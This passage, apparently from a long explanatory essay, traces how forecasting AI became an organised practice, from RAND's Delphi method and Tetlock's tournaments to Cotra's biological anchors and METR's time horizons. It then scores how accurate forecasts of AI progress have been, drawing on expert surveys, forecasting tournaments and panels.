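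A better test would ask similar researchers the same question and tell a randomly chosen half that their names would appear beside their answers. If that half gave lower probabilities or skipped the question more often, the difference would measure self-censorship directly. To test for pluralistic ignorance, a survey could ask each person for their own estimate and for their guess at a typical colleague's estimate. AI Impacts came close in 2023 when it asked 671 people how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, but that question did not cover how dangerous it would be.

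### Whether to ask for predictions at all

The UCL team left out probabilities on principle. O'Donovan and his colleagues object that the AI Impacts survey treated researchers "as possessing privileged access to relevant knowledge", as if building AI let people see its future. They think asking for the probability of extinction conceals how varied and uncertain researchers' views are, and prevents people from describing risk in their own terms. They also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. Critics quoted by Scientific American repeat the complaint that speculative futures distract from present harms.

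Here, scholars of science apply the norm against forecasting to the scientists they study. They object to giving a guess the authority of expertise. Like others who defend the norm, they don't claim to know that the forecasts are wrong.

Grace agrees that the guesses are unreliable. She and her colleagues wrote in their report on the 2023 survey that their respondents were experts in AI, not forecasting, and that specialists often forecast badly even in their own subject. She defends the survey by saying it disproved the common assumption that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction. If true, that would have been a good reason for the public to relax. The forecasts don't have to be accurate to show that some researchers are worried. She also argues that governments bet on the future whenever they hurry or regulate a technology, so without many informed guesses they would rely on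 the unstated guess of whichever official makes the decision.

The complaint about hidden uncertainty is the weakest of the UCL team's objections. In 2023, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, and Grace and her colleagues published the spread of answers as well as the medians. Asking people for their single greatest worry reveals less about uncertainty, because the answer doesn't include how likely they think it is. The objection that a question can suggest an idea is stronger. Every AI Impacts respondent who finished had read the word "extinction", whereas those in the UCL survey had to consider it only if they thought of it themselves.

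O'Donovan and his colleagues did ask for a long-range forecast, though one without a date. They asked whether people agreed that "artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable", and deliberately left AGI undefined. 51% agreed and 24% disagreed. Respondents also made forecasts when they described their worries. One feared "massive unemployment, as this time there may be no way out".

Each survey design probably misses different people. A researcher who thinks scientists shouldn't guess about the distant future has little reason to open an e-mail about "the future of AI progress", even for $50, so surveys that ask for forecasts are likely to miss the people who follow the norm most strictly. The UCL survey had a better chance of reaching them, but it did not ask how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

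## How forecasting AI became an organised practice

A survey like AI Impacts' records what each researcher guessed alone, often within minutes. Decades earlier, RAND researchers had looked for a more careful way to use expert opinion. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes a trial that RAND had run about ten years before and kept secret. Seven specialists took the part of a Soviet planner and estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions production by a set amount. They answered five questionnaires over several weeks without discussing them with one another, and between rounds the researchers passed on facts that other specialists had raised. The estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs at first and, after some corrections, from 167 to 360 at the end.

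Helmer set out stricter rules for the Delphi method in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967). Experts answer four questionnaires. After each round, the organisers find the range that contains the middle half of the answers and invite anyone outside it to defend or change their answer. If the middle half of the answers dated an invention between 1980 and 1995, a member who had answered 2030 would be asked to justify that date or change it. Dalkey explained in *Experiments in Group Prediction* (1968) that nobody learns who gave which answer and that the result is a statistic such as the median.

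The Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation that Helmer helped to found, says round-table discussions often suffer from compromise, strong personalities and deference to senior people. The Delphi method dealt with these problems by keeping panellists anonymous, which also let scientists forecast without putting their names to a date. In a large RAND study of 1964, one panel's median date for a machine that could score above 150 on a standard IQ test was 1990.

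However, experts on a panel can come to agree without learning anything that makes their answers more accurate, because an expert who keeps an unusual answer has to write a defence of it, while one who moves to the middle does not. In *Delphi Assessment*, a report that RAND itself published, Sackman (1974) called the method "unreliable and scientifically unvalidated" and advised people to stop using it until experiments had established its principles.

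### Tetlock and the intelligence tournaments

In 1984 the psychologist Philip Tetlock began a large-scale comparison of experts' forecasts with what actually happened. He had joined a National Research Council committee on preventing nuclear war. When Mikhail Gorbachev started to reform the Soviet Union, which hardly anyone had predicted, Tetlock noticed that liberals and conservatives each explained why the reforms fitted their own theory.

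Over nearly twenty years, Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. He asked for probabilities on questions with clear outcomes, such as whether a country's growth would rise, fall or stay the same. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the experts did little better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple formulas that extended recent trends. Experts who appeared in the media more often were less accurate, as were those who relied on one big idea to explain events.

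These results seem to support the norm against forecasting, because knowing a subject did not qualify people to predict its future. But some experts did consistently better than others, so forecasting was partly a skill that researchers could study.

The American intelligence agencies needed that skill. They had failed to foresee the attacks of September 2001 and then wrongly judged that Iraq possessed weapons of mass destruction. In 2011 their research agency, IARPA, started a four-year tournament in which five research teams forecast hundreds of world events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. They recruited thousands of volunteers, trained some of them to look up how often similar events had happened, put some in teams, and gave more weight to forecasts from people with good records. They called roughly the top 2% superforecasters.

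Most questions closed within a year, so forecasters built up records that people could use to tell skill from luck. Long-range forecasts remained hard to check. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner wrote in *Superforecasting* (2015) that they knew of no evidence that anyone could predict anything beyond the obvious about politics or economics ten years ahead.

### How the practice reached AI

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astronomer Greg Laughlin started the forecasting website Metaculus in 2015, a year after Aguirre helped found the Future of Life Institute. Anyone can forecast there, with or without a degree. Question writers must specify in advance what would settle a question, which partly overcomes the vagueness of terms like AGI. One question from 2020 was when a single system would pass a form of Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam, work out what ambiguous pronouns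 refer to, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Forecasters could then disagree about a date without first agreeing on what intelligence is, though readers may doubt that a system with those four abilities would be generally intelligent.

AI Impacts, which Katja Grace and the AI researcher Paul Christiano founded in 2014, looked for evidence in history as well as in surveys. It collected cases in which a technology had jumped far ahead of its previous trend, to see how often such jumps happen.

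Open Philanthropy, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, paid for much of this work. It had a practical use for the forecasts, because a foundation should spend its money differently if it expects powerful AI in ten years than if it expects it in eighty. It gave grants to Tetlock, AI Impacts and Metaculus, and its own staff also made forecasts. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into groups working on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Transformer is a news site that gets most of its money from the same foundation.

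Tetlock and others founded the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022 to extend tournament methods to questions that will stay open for decades. Nobody can score a forecast of extinction by 2100, so the organisers of the institute's 2022 tournament rewarded participants partly for predicting one another's answers. The institute's chief executive argues that prediction markets, where people bet on events, suit such questions poorly. Traders have little reason to tie up money for decades or to correct a very small probability, and they gain nothing by explaining their reasoning.

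The institute's leaders say they have informed the safety policies of frontier AI companies and advised senior American security officials, but most details are confidential, so outsiders can't judge how much the advice mattered. The institute has also done commissioned research for Coefficient Giving, one of its funders. When a funder uses forecasts it paid for to choose its next grants, it may be learning from them, or it may mostly be hearing from people who already share its outlook.

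### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra wrote the most influential of these early forecasts in 2020, when she worked at Open Philanthropy. She estimated when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She circulated the forecast online as a draft and did not publish it in a journal.

Cotra estimated that a human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ simple calculations a second. She then used several biological comparisons, or anchors, to guess how much calculation it would take to train a machine with similar abilities. A brain does about 10²⁴ calculations in its first 30 years, which is about a billion (10⁹) seconds. The nervous systems of all the animals that ever lived did perhaps 10⁴¹ over the course of evolution. She gave most weight to estimates between these extremes, for an artificial network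 that does about as much calculation as a brain. The amount of calculation needed to train such a network depends on how long it must act before it gets feedback on how well it did.

| Anchor | What it assumes training requires | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | About as much calculation as a brain does while a person grows up | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
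| Medium horizon | The same network, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same network, with feedback after weeks or years | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | As much calculation as all animal nervous systems have done | 10% |
| None of these | More than any of the anchors implies | 10% |

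Finally, Cotra projected when a developer could pay for each amount of computing. She assumed that computing would become cheaper, that better algorithms would reduce the amount needed, and that companies would spend more. For each year, she added up the weighted chances that training had become affordable, which gave an even chance by about 2050.

A simplified version shows how the parts combine. Suppose training needs 10³² calculations and the largest affordable project can do 10²⁶, a millionth as many, which leaves a gap of about 20 doublings. Suppose also that the price of computing halves every two and a half years, the amount needed halves equally fast, and spending doubles every two years. The gap then shrinks by 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.3 doublings a year and closes in about 15 years. If training needs a thousand times more calculations, closing the gap takes only eight years longer. But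 the lifetime and evolution anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, which at this rate amounts to more than 40 years. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the weight given to each anchor, and Cotra set the weights using her own judgement.

Unlike a bare guess, Cotra's method let readers change an assumption they disliked and recalculate. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that brains and evolution use computation so differently from engineers that neither is much of a guide to how much AI needs, and that Hans Moravec's forecasts had relied on the same kind of reasoning. In August 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough. In 2023 her colleague Tom Davidson published a model that added the effect of early AI speeding up work on later AI. By 2025 forecasters had started to rely less on estimates of how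 much computation AI needs and more on what existing models could do.

### METR's measure of task length

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring AI by how long the tasks it can complete take people. Their organisation, METR, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. Picking out which of four files is a shell script takes a person three seconds, fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests financial trades takes eight hours.

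Skilled people then spent more than 2,500 hours attempting most of the tasks, and METR recorded how long each successful attempt took. It gave the same tasks to 13 AI models released since 2019 and scored the results automatically. The researchers fitted a curve to each model's chance of success, which falls as tasks take people longer. The curve is 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ), where t is the time a person needs and b sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so METR calls h the model's 50% time horizon.

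The best model of early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes, meaning that it would succeed at about half of the tasks that take a person that long, however long the model itself takes. Kwa and his colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were about five times shorter, so such a model would succeed at about 80% of tasks that take a person ten minutes. By the same curve, it would succeed at only about 20% of tasks that take a person four hours.

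The horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. To go from 50 minutes to a working month of 167 hours, it would have to double between seven and eight times, a 200-fold increase. At seven months per doubling, that would take about four and a half years, until 2029. Kwa and colleagues gave a range from late 2028 to early 2031 and warned that the trend could change. They also found that models did worse on messier tasks. Outside contractors in their study took 5 to 18 times longer than METR's own staff to fix problems in its software, so a horizon depends heavily on whose time is measured.

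Cotra's model had also treated the length of tasks as important, but Cotra had to guess which length mattered, while METR measured lengths. Forecasters could also check an extrapolation from METR's measurements within months. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that he had thought a horizon of eight hours was possible by that summer if progress became very fast. Models had not reached it, so he revised his timeline.

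METR has had to keep changing the test because models keep outgrowing it. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks and found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, compared with 165 days on the old set. The estimate for one model, GPT-5, rose by 55%, and METR attributed such changes mainly to the new tasks and to chance variation between runs. People had been timed on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks, and METR estimated the times for the rest. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote that a new model's horizon was about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. In January she had guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, but by March she thought this was much too low.

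People outside METR have checked its time horizon estimates. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 AIs and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were about equally hard for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both count as tenfold gains on METR's scale. A pseudonymous blogger, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time barely changed, while individual horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is mostly reassuring for forecasters who extend the trend, because a single error of that size shifts a forecast date by little more than one doubling time.

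A more serious question is whether the trend holds for ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about AI use inside the companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam was criticising extrapolations that others had made by combining METR's data with another index, but forecasters use such extrapolations too.

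METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure" and adds longer, more open-ended tasks. In one, AI models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Sayash Kapoor, who has criticised extinction probabilities, welcomed the more creative tasks. He had objected to forecasts that rest on nothing measurable. METR's chart does start from measurements, though it covers what AI can do and not whether people will lose control of it.

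### Forecasting as community-building

In 2024, Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang gave a sociological explanation of AI forecasting. They described the people who work on AI catastrophe as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. Many of its members came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how donations and careers can do the most good.

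Ahmed and her colleagues traced where the community's main ideas came from, then examined four practices that hold it together: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argued that these practices reinforce one another, and illustrated this with an imagined student who reads *Superintelligence* with a campus group, chooses a career to reduce AI risk, joins a technology company and keeps reading the community's forums. As such people spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, their ideas gain influence in all three at once.

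In this account, forecasting produces estimates, but it also gives people a reason to join the community and donors a reason to pay. Prizes were sometimes tied to forecasts. In September 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could substantially change its probabilities about AI. His company went bankrupt two months later, and Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest in 2023. The main criticism is that the community's moral convictions and its claims to knowledge have become hard to separate, so outsiders need to understand the convictions to judge the claims. A reader who sees the same early predicted date in a forum, a careers guide and a grant announcement may mistake it for three independent opinions when it came from one report.

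The study describes one community and, by design, doesn't examine rival groups in depth, including researchers who concentrate on AI's present harms. It therefore can't show that these habits are unusual. Other fields also have prizes, recruitment and dominant funders. The community didn't invent the underlying worry either. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* adopts Ahmed's account but also quotes Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning about machines becoming dominant, which predates all these institutions.

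Direct replies to the study are hard to find. When someone posted its abstract on a forum the community uses, a reader complained mainly that it was hard to follow. The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive gave a more useful reply to a different critic, who doubted that forecasting deserved its funding. He said the institute recruits experts who would never join a forecasting website so that it can compare their forecasts with the safety community's. He was surprised that so few of these experts predicted the sweeping changes that AI company leaders talk about. An institute that existed only to confirm the community's beliefs would have little reason to publish that result.

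### Distance from universities

The community could forecast freely partly because it didn't depend on universities. The AI professor David Krueger told Transformer that, until recently, most academics considered work on existential risk from AI "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". People working at a foundation or a non-profit didn't need those academics to hire them or approve their papers. This arrangement suited long speculative reports like Cotra's, which would have fitted few journals.

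This freedom also made publishing faster. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to review a paper, which is a long time for people who expect AI to transform the world within a few years. But Transformer argues that the community also gave up scrutiny and public trust. Its members often share funders, offices and homes, and the specialist forum where many of them publish admits new members once existing ones trust them. The article cites researchers who compared some work on deceptive AI with the ape-language studies of the 1970s, in which scientists read more into the animals' signs than was there.

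It is less clear that forecasting in particular became less rigorous. Sackman criticised Delphi even though the method had Pentagon funding and had appeared in journal articles. METR publishes its data and code, which allowed a statistician and an amateur to find weaknesses within months. Peer review might have caught some of these earlier, but reviewers seldom recalculate a paper's results. A hostile reviewer would, however, have attacked Cotra's choice of weights, whereas most of her early readers already thought the question worth asking.

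### Forecasts in official documents

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after a summit in Britain in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts worked on the second edition, published in February 2026. The report describes several plausible paths to 2030 rather than predicting a single one. Progress could slow or stall, continue at its present rate, or speed up sharply because AI helps with AI research. The report extends METR's trend to software tasks that take people days, but only on the condition that the trend continues. It also reports that experts disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI, and does not try to settle the question.

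Scientists can discuss distant events this way without breaking the norm against forecasting. A statement that begins "if the trend continues" is a conditional prediction of the kind Popper allowed, and describing other people's disagreement requires no forecast.

Anthropic went further by letting its own expectations trigger a safety rule. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists levels of AI ability at which the company plans stronger precautions, including one for AI that speeds up AI research. That level applies if Anthropic comes to "observe or expect" progress at double the earlier rate, automation is plausibly a large part of the reason, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so if AI training normally improved 9-fold in a year, the doubled rate would be 81-fold (9 × 9).

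On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had reached this threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and the overall pace of its work, not on the performance of its current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that a company might act on an expectation because, by the time tests show that progress has sped up, the research behind the acceleration is already finished. In a version filed eight days earlier, Anthropic had admitted that it had previously noticed such an acceleration only after it happened.

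Some evidence came from measurement. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. Much of the gain probably came from AI itself. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models. However, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

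Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She reasoned that progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power for training, so doubling the overall rate of progress requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power grows no faster than before, the work must speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find, so she settled on a speed-up in work of about ten times, with a wide margin. If the acceleration feeds on itself, a "naive extrapolation" gives superintelligence within a year. In 2020, her median estimate for a less demanding event was thirty years away.

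Anthropic's declaration lacks the detail that forecasting tournaments require. Zinner points out that the company did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material Anthropic withheld. The company's expectation now counts as an official finding, but nobody outside the company can score its accuracy.

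Acting on an unproved forecast is also easier for Anthropic than it once would have been, because its policy now calls for paperwork and research rather than a halt. In February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to stop training if its models' abilities far outstripped safety research, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the present policy, if the threshold is met, Anthropic must keep detailed records of AI development, carry out ambitious security research, test its models' behaviour and publish risk reports.

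### Why forecasting became acceptable

Proven accuracy can explain only part of the change. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that closed within months, and long-range AI forecasts benefited from that reputation. People were using Cotra's model and the extinction tournament's forecasts long before anyone could know whether they were right. METR's trend is a partial exception, because it has been tested repeatedly against new models since 2025.

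Open Philanthropy had been paying for reports, staff and prizes for years before governments took much interest, so the methods were ready when they did. Without the foundation, there would probably have been fewer forecasters in 2022, and Cotra might have had no employer willing to pay for a report on AI forecasting. But its funding does not explain why governments became interested, since it could not make thirty countries commission a scientific assessment.

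The organisations that adopted forecasts usually had a decision they couldn't postpone. RAND had to advise the Air Force on nuclear war, the intelligence agencies had to warn presidents, a foundation had to spend its money, and Anthropic had to decide when to tighten security. None of them could wait for evidence that would meet a journal's standard of proof. People kept using Delphi after Sackman criticised it, presumably because they still needed estimates and many saw no better method.

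That need is old, but governments began to use AI forecasts widely only after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Anthropic published its first scaling policy in September 2023, and the summit that led to the Safety Report followed two months later. Visible progress in AI is therefore the best explanation for the timing. It made the distant future seem closer and gave forecasters something to measure. By then, funding and the tournaments' reputation had supplied people and methods that officials could turn to. The order of events doesn't rule out that officials would have consulted any group with numbers ready.

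## How accurate forecasts about AI have been

People who think scientists shouldn't forecast AI often assume that the forecasts would be poor. Enough forecast dates have now passed to check this assumption and to compare AI researchers with other forecasters.

The usual way to grade a probability forecast is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. For an event that happened, a forecaster who said 2% scores (1 − 0.02)², or 0.96, and one who said 25% scores (1 − 0.25)², or 0.56. The second forecaster did less badly. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

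The Brier score, on which lower is better, gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. Suppose a forecaster correctly believes that an event has a 10% chance. Saying 10% gives an average score of 0.09, while rounding down to 0% gives 0.10 and exaggerating to 30% gives 0.13.

A forecaster's score means little unless readers know how hard the questions were. The blogger Scott Alexander points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that a perfect record of predicting whether the sun will rise is unimpressive, so it is more useful to compare forecasters who answered the same questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that on ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters scored 0.081 in October 2025 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 (lower is better).

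### Predictions of human-level AI since 1950

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 257 predictions about AI, going back to 1950, that researchers at Yudkowsky's institute had collected. Ninety-five of them gave a date for an AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong turned each of these into a single year, for example by taking the midpoint of a range.

Predictions of when AI would arrive often differed by fifty years. The most common prediction was that it was about two decades away. Armstrong and Sotala counted 62 predictions as expert, and 21 of these placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 they counted as non-expert. Such a date is convenient for forecasters because it is close enough to make their present work sound relevant but may fall after their careers end. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the more cynical theory that people expect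 AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying of old age, as only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala had expected forecasts of human-level AI to be poor. Psychologists have found that experts judge best when they repeat similar tasks and soon learn whether they were right, and people who make these forecasts get almost no such feedback. Human-level AI is also harder to predict if it needs new ideas and not only more work and money, which managers can estimate fairly well. Mathematicians, for example, seldom guess when someone will solve a famous problem.

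Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts', rested on a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the data had no column for who was an expert. They had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", meaning expert opinion without further reasons. Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and Hans Moravec were each counted as both an expert and a non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

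Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by occupation for Grace's article. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a version of the data with 65 predictions, after duplicates and survey averages were removed.

| Group | Predictions of AI in 10 to 25 years | Predictions of AI in more than 75 years | Median year, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
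| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The groups clearly differ, but the last column covers only 41 predictions. People who think AGI is near have more reason to specialise in it, so the AGI researchers' earlier dates may not come from better knowledge. Most of the predicted dates are still in the future, so the table can't show which group is more accurate.

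Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 predictions that had already failed followed the same pattern as the rest, and suspected that newer predictions shared their errors. The comparison is flawed because a prediction could have failed by 2012 only if it named a fairly early date, so the dates in the failed predictions were bound to cluster soon after the predictions were made.

AI Impacts found that people who volunteered predictions in public gave dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people gave in surveys. If people censored themselves when speaking publicly, their dates would be later than those in surveys. But the public predictions leave out researchers who kept quiet, so the gap may only mean that people with exciting forecasts are more eager to publish them.

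### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to study persuasion and to learn whether accuracy on short-range questions correlated with any particular view of long-range risks. The 169 participants were either superforecasters or experts in AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general.

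*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process. Participants forecast alone, then discussed the questions in a team of only experts or only superforecasters, then joined a team that mixed the two groups, and finally read another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

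After all this, the AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was still 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. The experts who finished may have been an unusual group, since about half of those who started dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute then tried again with 22 people who disagreed even more. In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the concerned group, all experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. Neither group moved far towards the other. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would, on average, narrow the twenty-point gap by only about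 one percentage point.

The two groups were much closer about the next thousand years. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics a 30% chance, that AI would cause at least one of a broader set of outcomes, which included extinction, a major fall in population and widespread misery. Part of their disagreement may therefore be about how soon AI will become powerful, which forecasters can test with short-range predictions.

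### How the tournament's AI forecasts turned out

By 2025, the organisers could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four were about AI's performance on tests, and both groups had expected much slower progress than occurred, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| What happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
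|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On the Olympiad question, these probabilities give Brier scores of about 0.84 for the experts and 0.95 for the superforecasters. Both scores are far worse than an answer of 50% would have received.

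Experts in the tournament were more accurate than superforecasters on AI but less accurate on green technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. In both fields, the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did. Specialists may simply be optimistic about the technologies they study, in which case the AI experts were partly lucky and their accuracy is weaker evidence that credentials help.

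Across all the questions the organisers could score, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, whose average score matched that of the bottom 3% of participants. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the present trend would continue. Many questions were about slow trends or rare events that didn't happen, for which these rules are hard to beat.

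Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. These combined forecasts may have been more accurate than assuming no change, but they were not more accurate than extending the past trend. A scientist who simply extends the trend may therefore forecast about as well as a careful panel that debates for months.

### The expert panel

In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly collects forecasts from AI scientists, people in industry, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. About half of the total variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

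In that report, published in November 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, the most famous open questions in mathematics. Todd wrote in October 2026 that AI seemed to have solved one the month before, though formal validation could take several years (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In a December 2024 survey, researchers' median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054.

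Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, joined the panel in August 2025. His article compares his own and others' forecasts with later events.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% at the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% at the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
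| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd underestimated progress on the two tests, even though he had expected faster progress than most of the panel. He thinks superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Someone who expected whatever the leaders promised in six months to take six to eighteen would have forecast well.

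One of the most accurate forecasts was *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025 and that many readers considered extreme. Todd cites the group's own estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario predicted. *AI 2027* underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

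Todd scored some forecasts before their deadlines, which makes underestimates easier to find. If someone predicted a score of 50% for December 2026, a score of 60% in October proves the forecast too low, but a score of 40% doesn't yet prove it too high. Early scoring can't explain errors as large as the ones on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, where AI passed the forecast for the end of 2026 a year early. Forecasters did better on AI's wider effects. Most expected no large change in employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees that none has occurred.

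The panel has raised its forecasts in response to its errors. In spring 2026 its members again forecast AI's effect on society by 2040, using a ten-level scale on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the experts' average had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. The superforecasters, who had been further off than the experts, raised their average more, from 7.50 to 7.89.

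In the same round, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would have an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours on METR's software tasks. On 8 May, before the round closed, METR reported an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

### What the panel's date for AGI means

The panel's forecast for AGI is easy to misquote. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost. The institute asked how likely most panel members were to agree before 2100 that such a system existed and, if they ever agreed, when that would be.

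The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of happening and, if it does happen, a 50% chance of happening by 2050. This makes the overall chance of AGI by 2050 about 40%. The same experts gave 2065 as the year by which the conditional chance reaches 75%, which makes the overall chance by then about 60%. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065, although combining medians in this way is only approximate. Superforecasters also gave 80%, but with a slightly earlier year, 2047.

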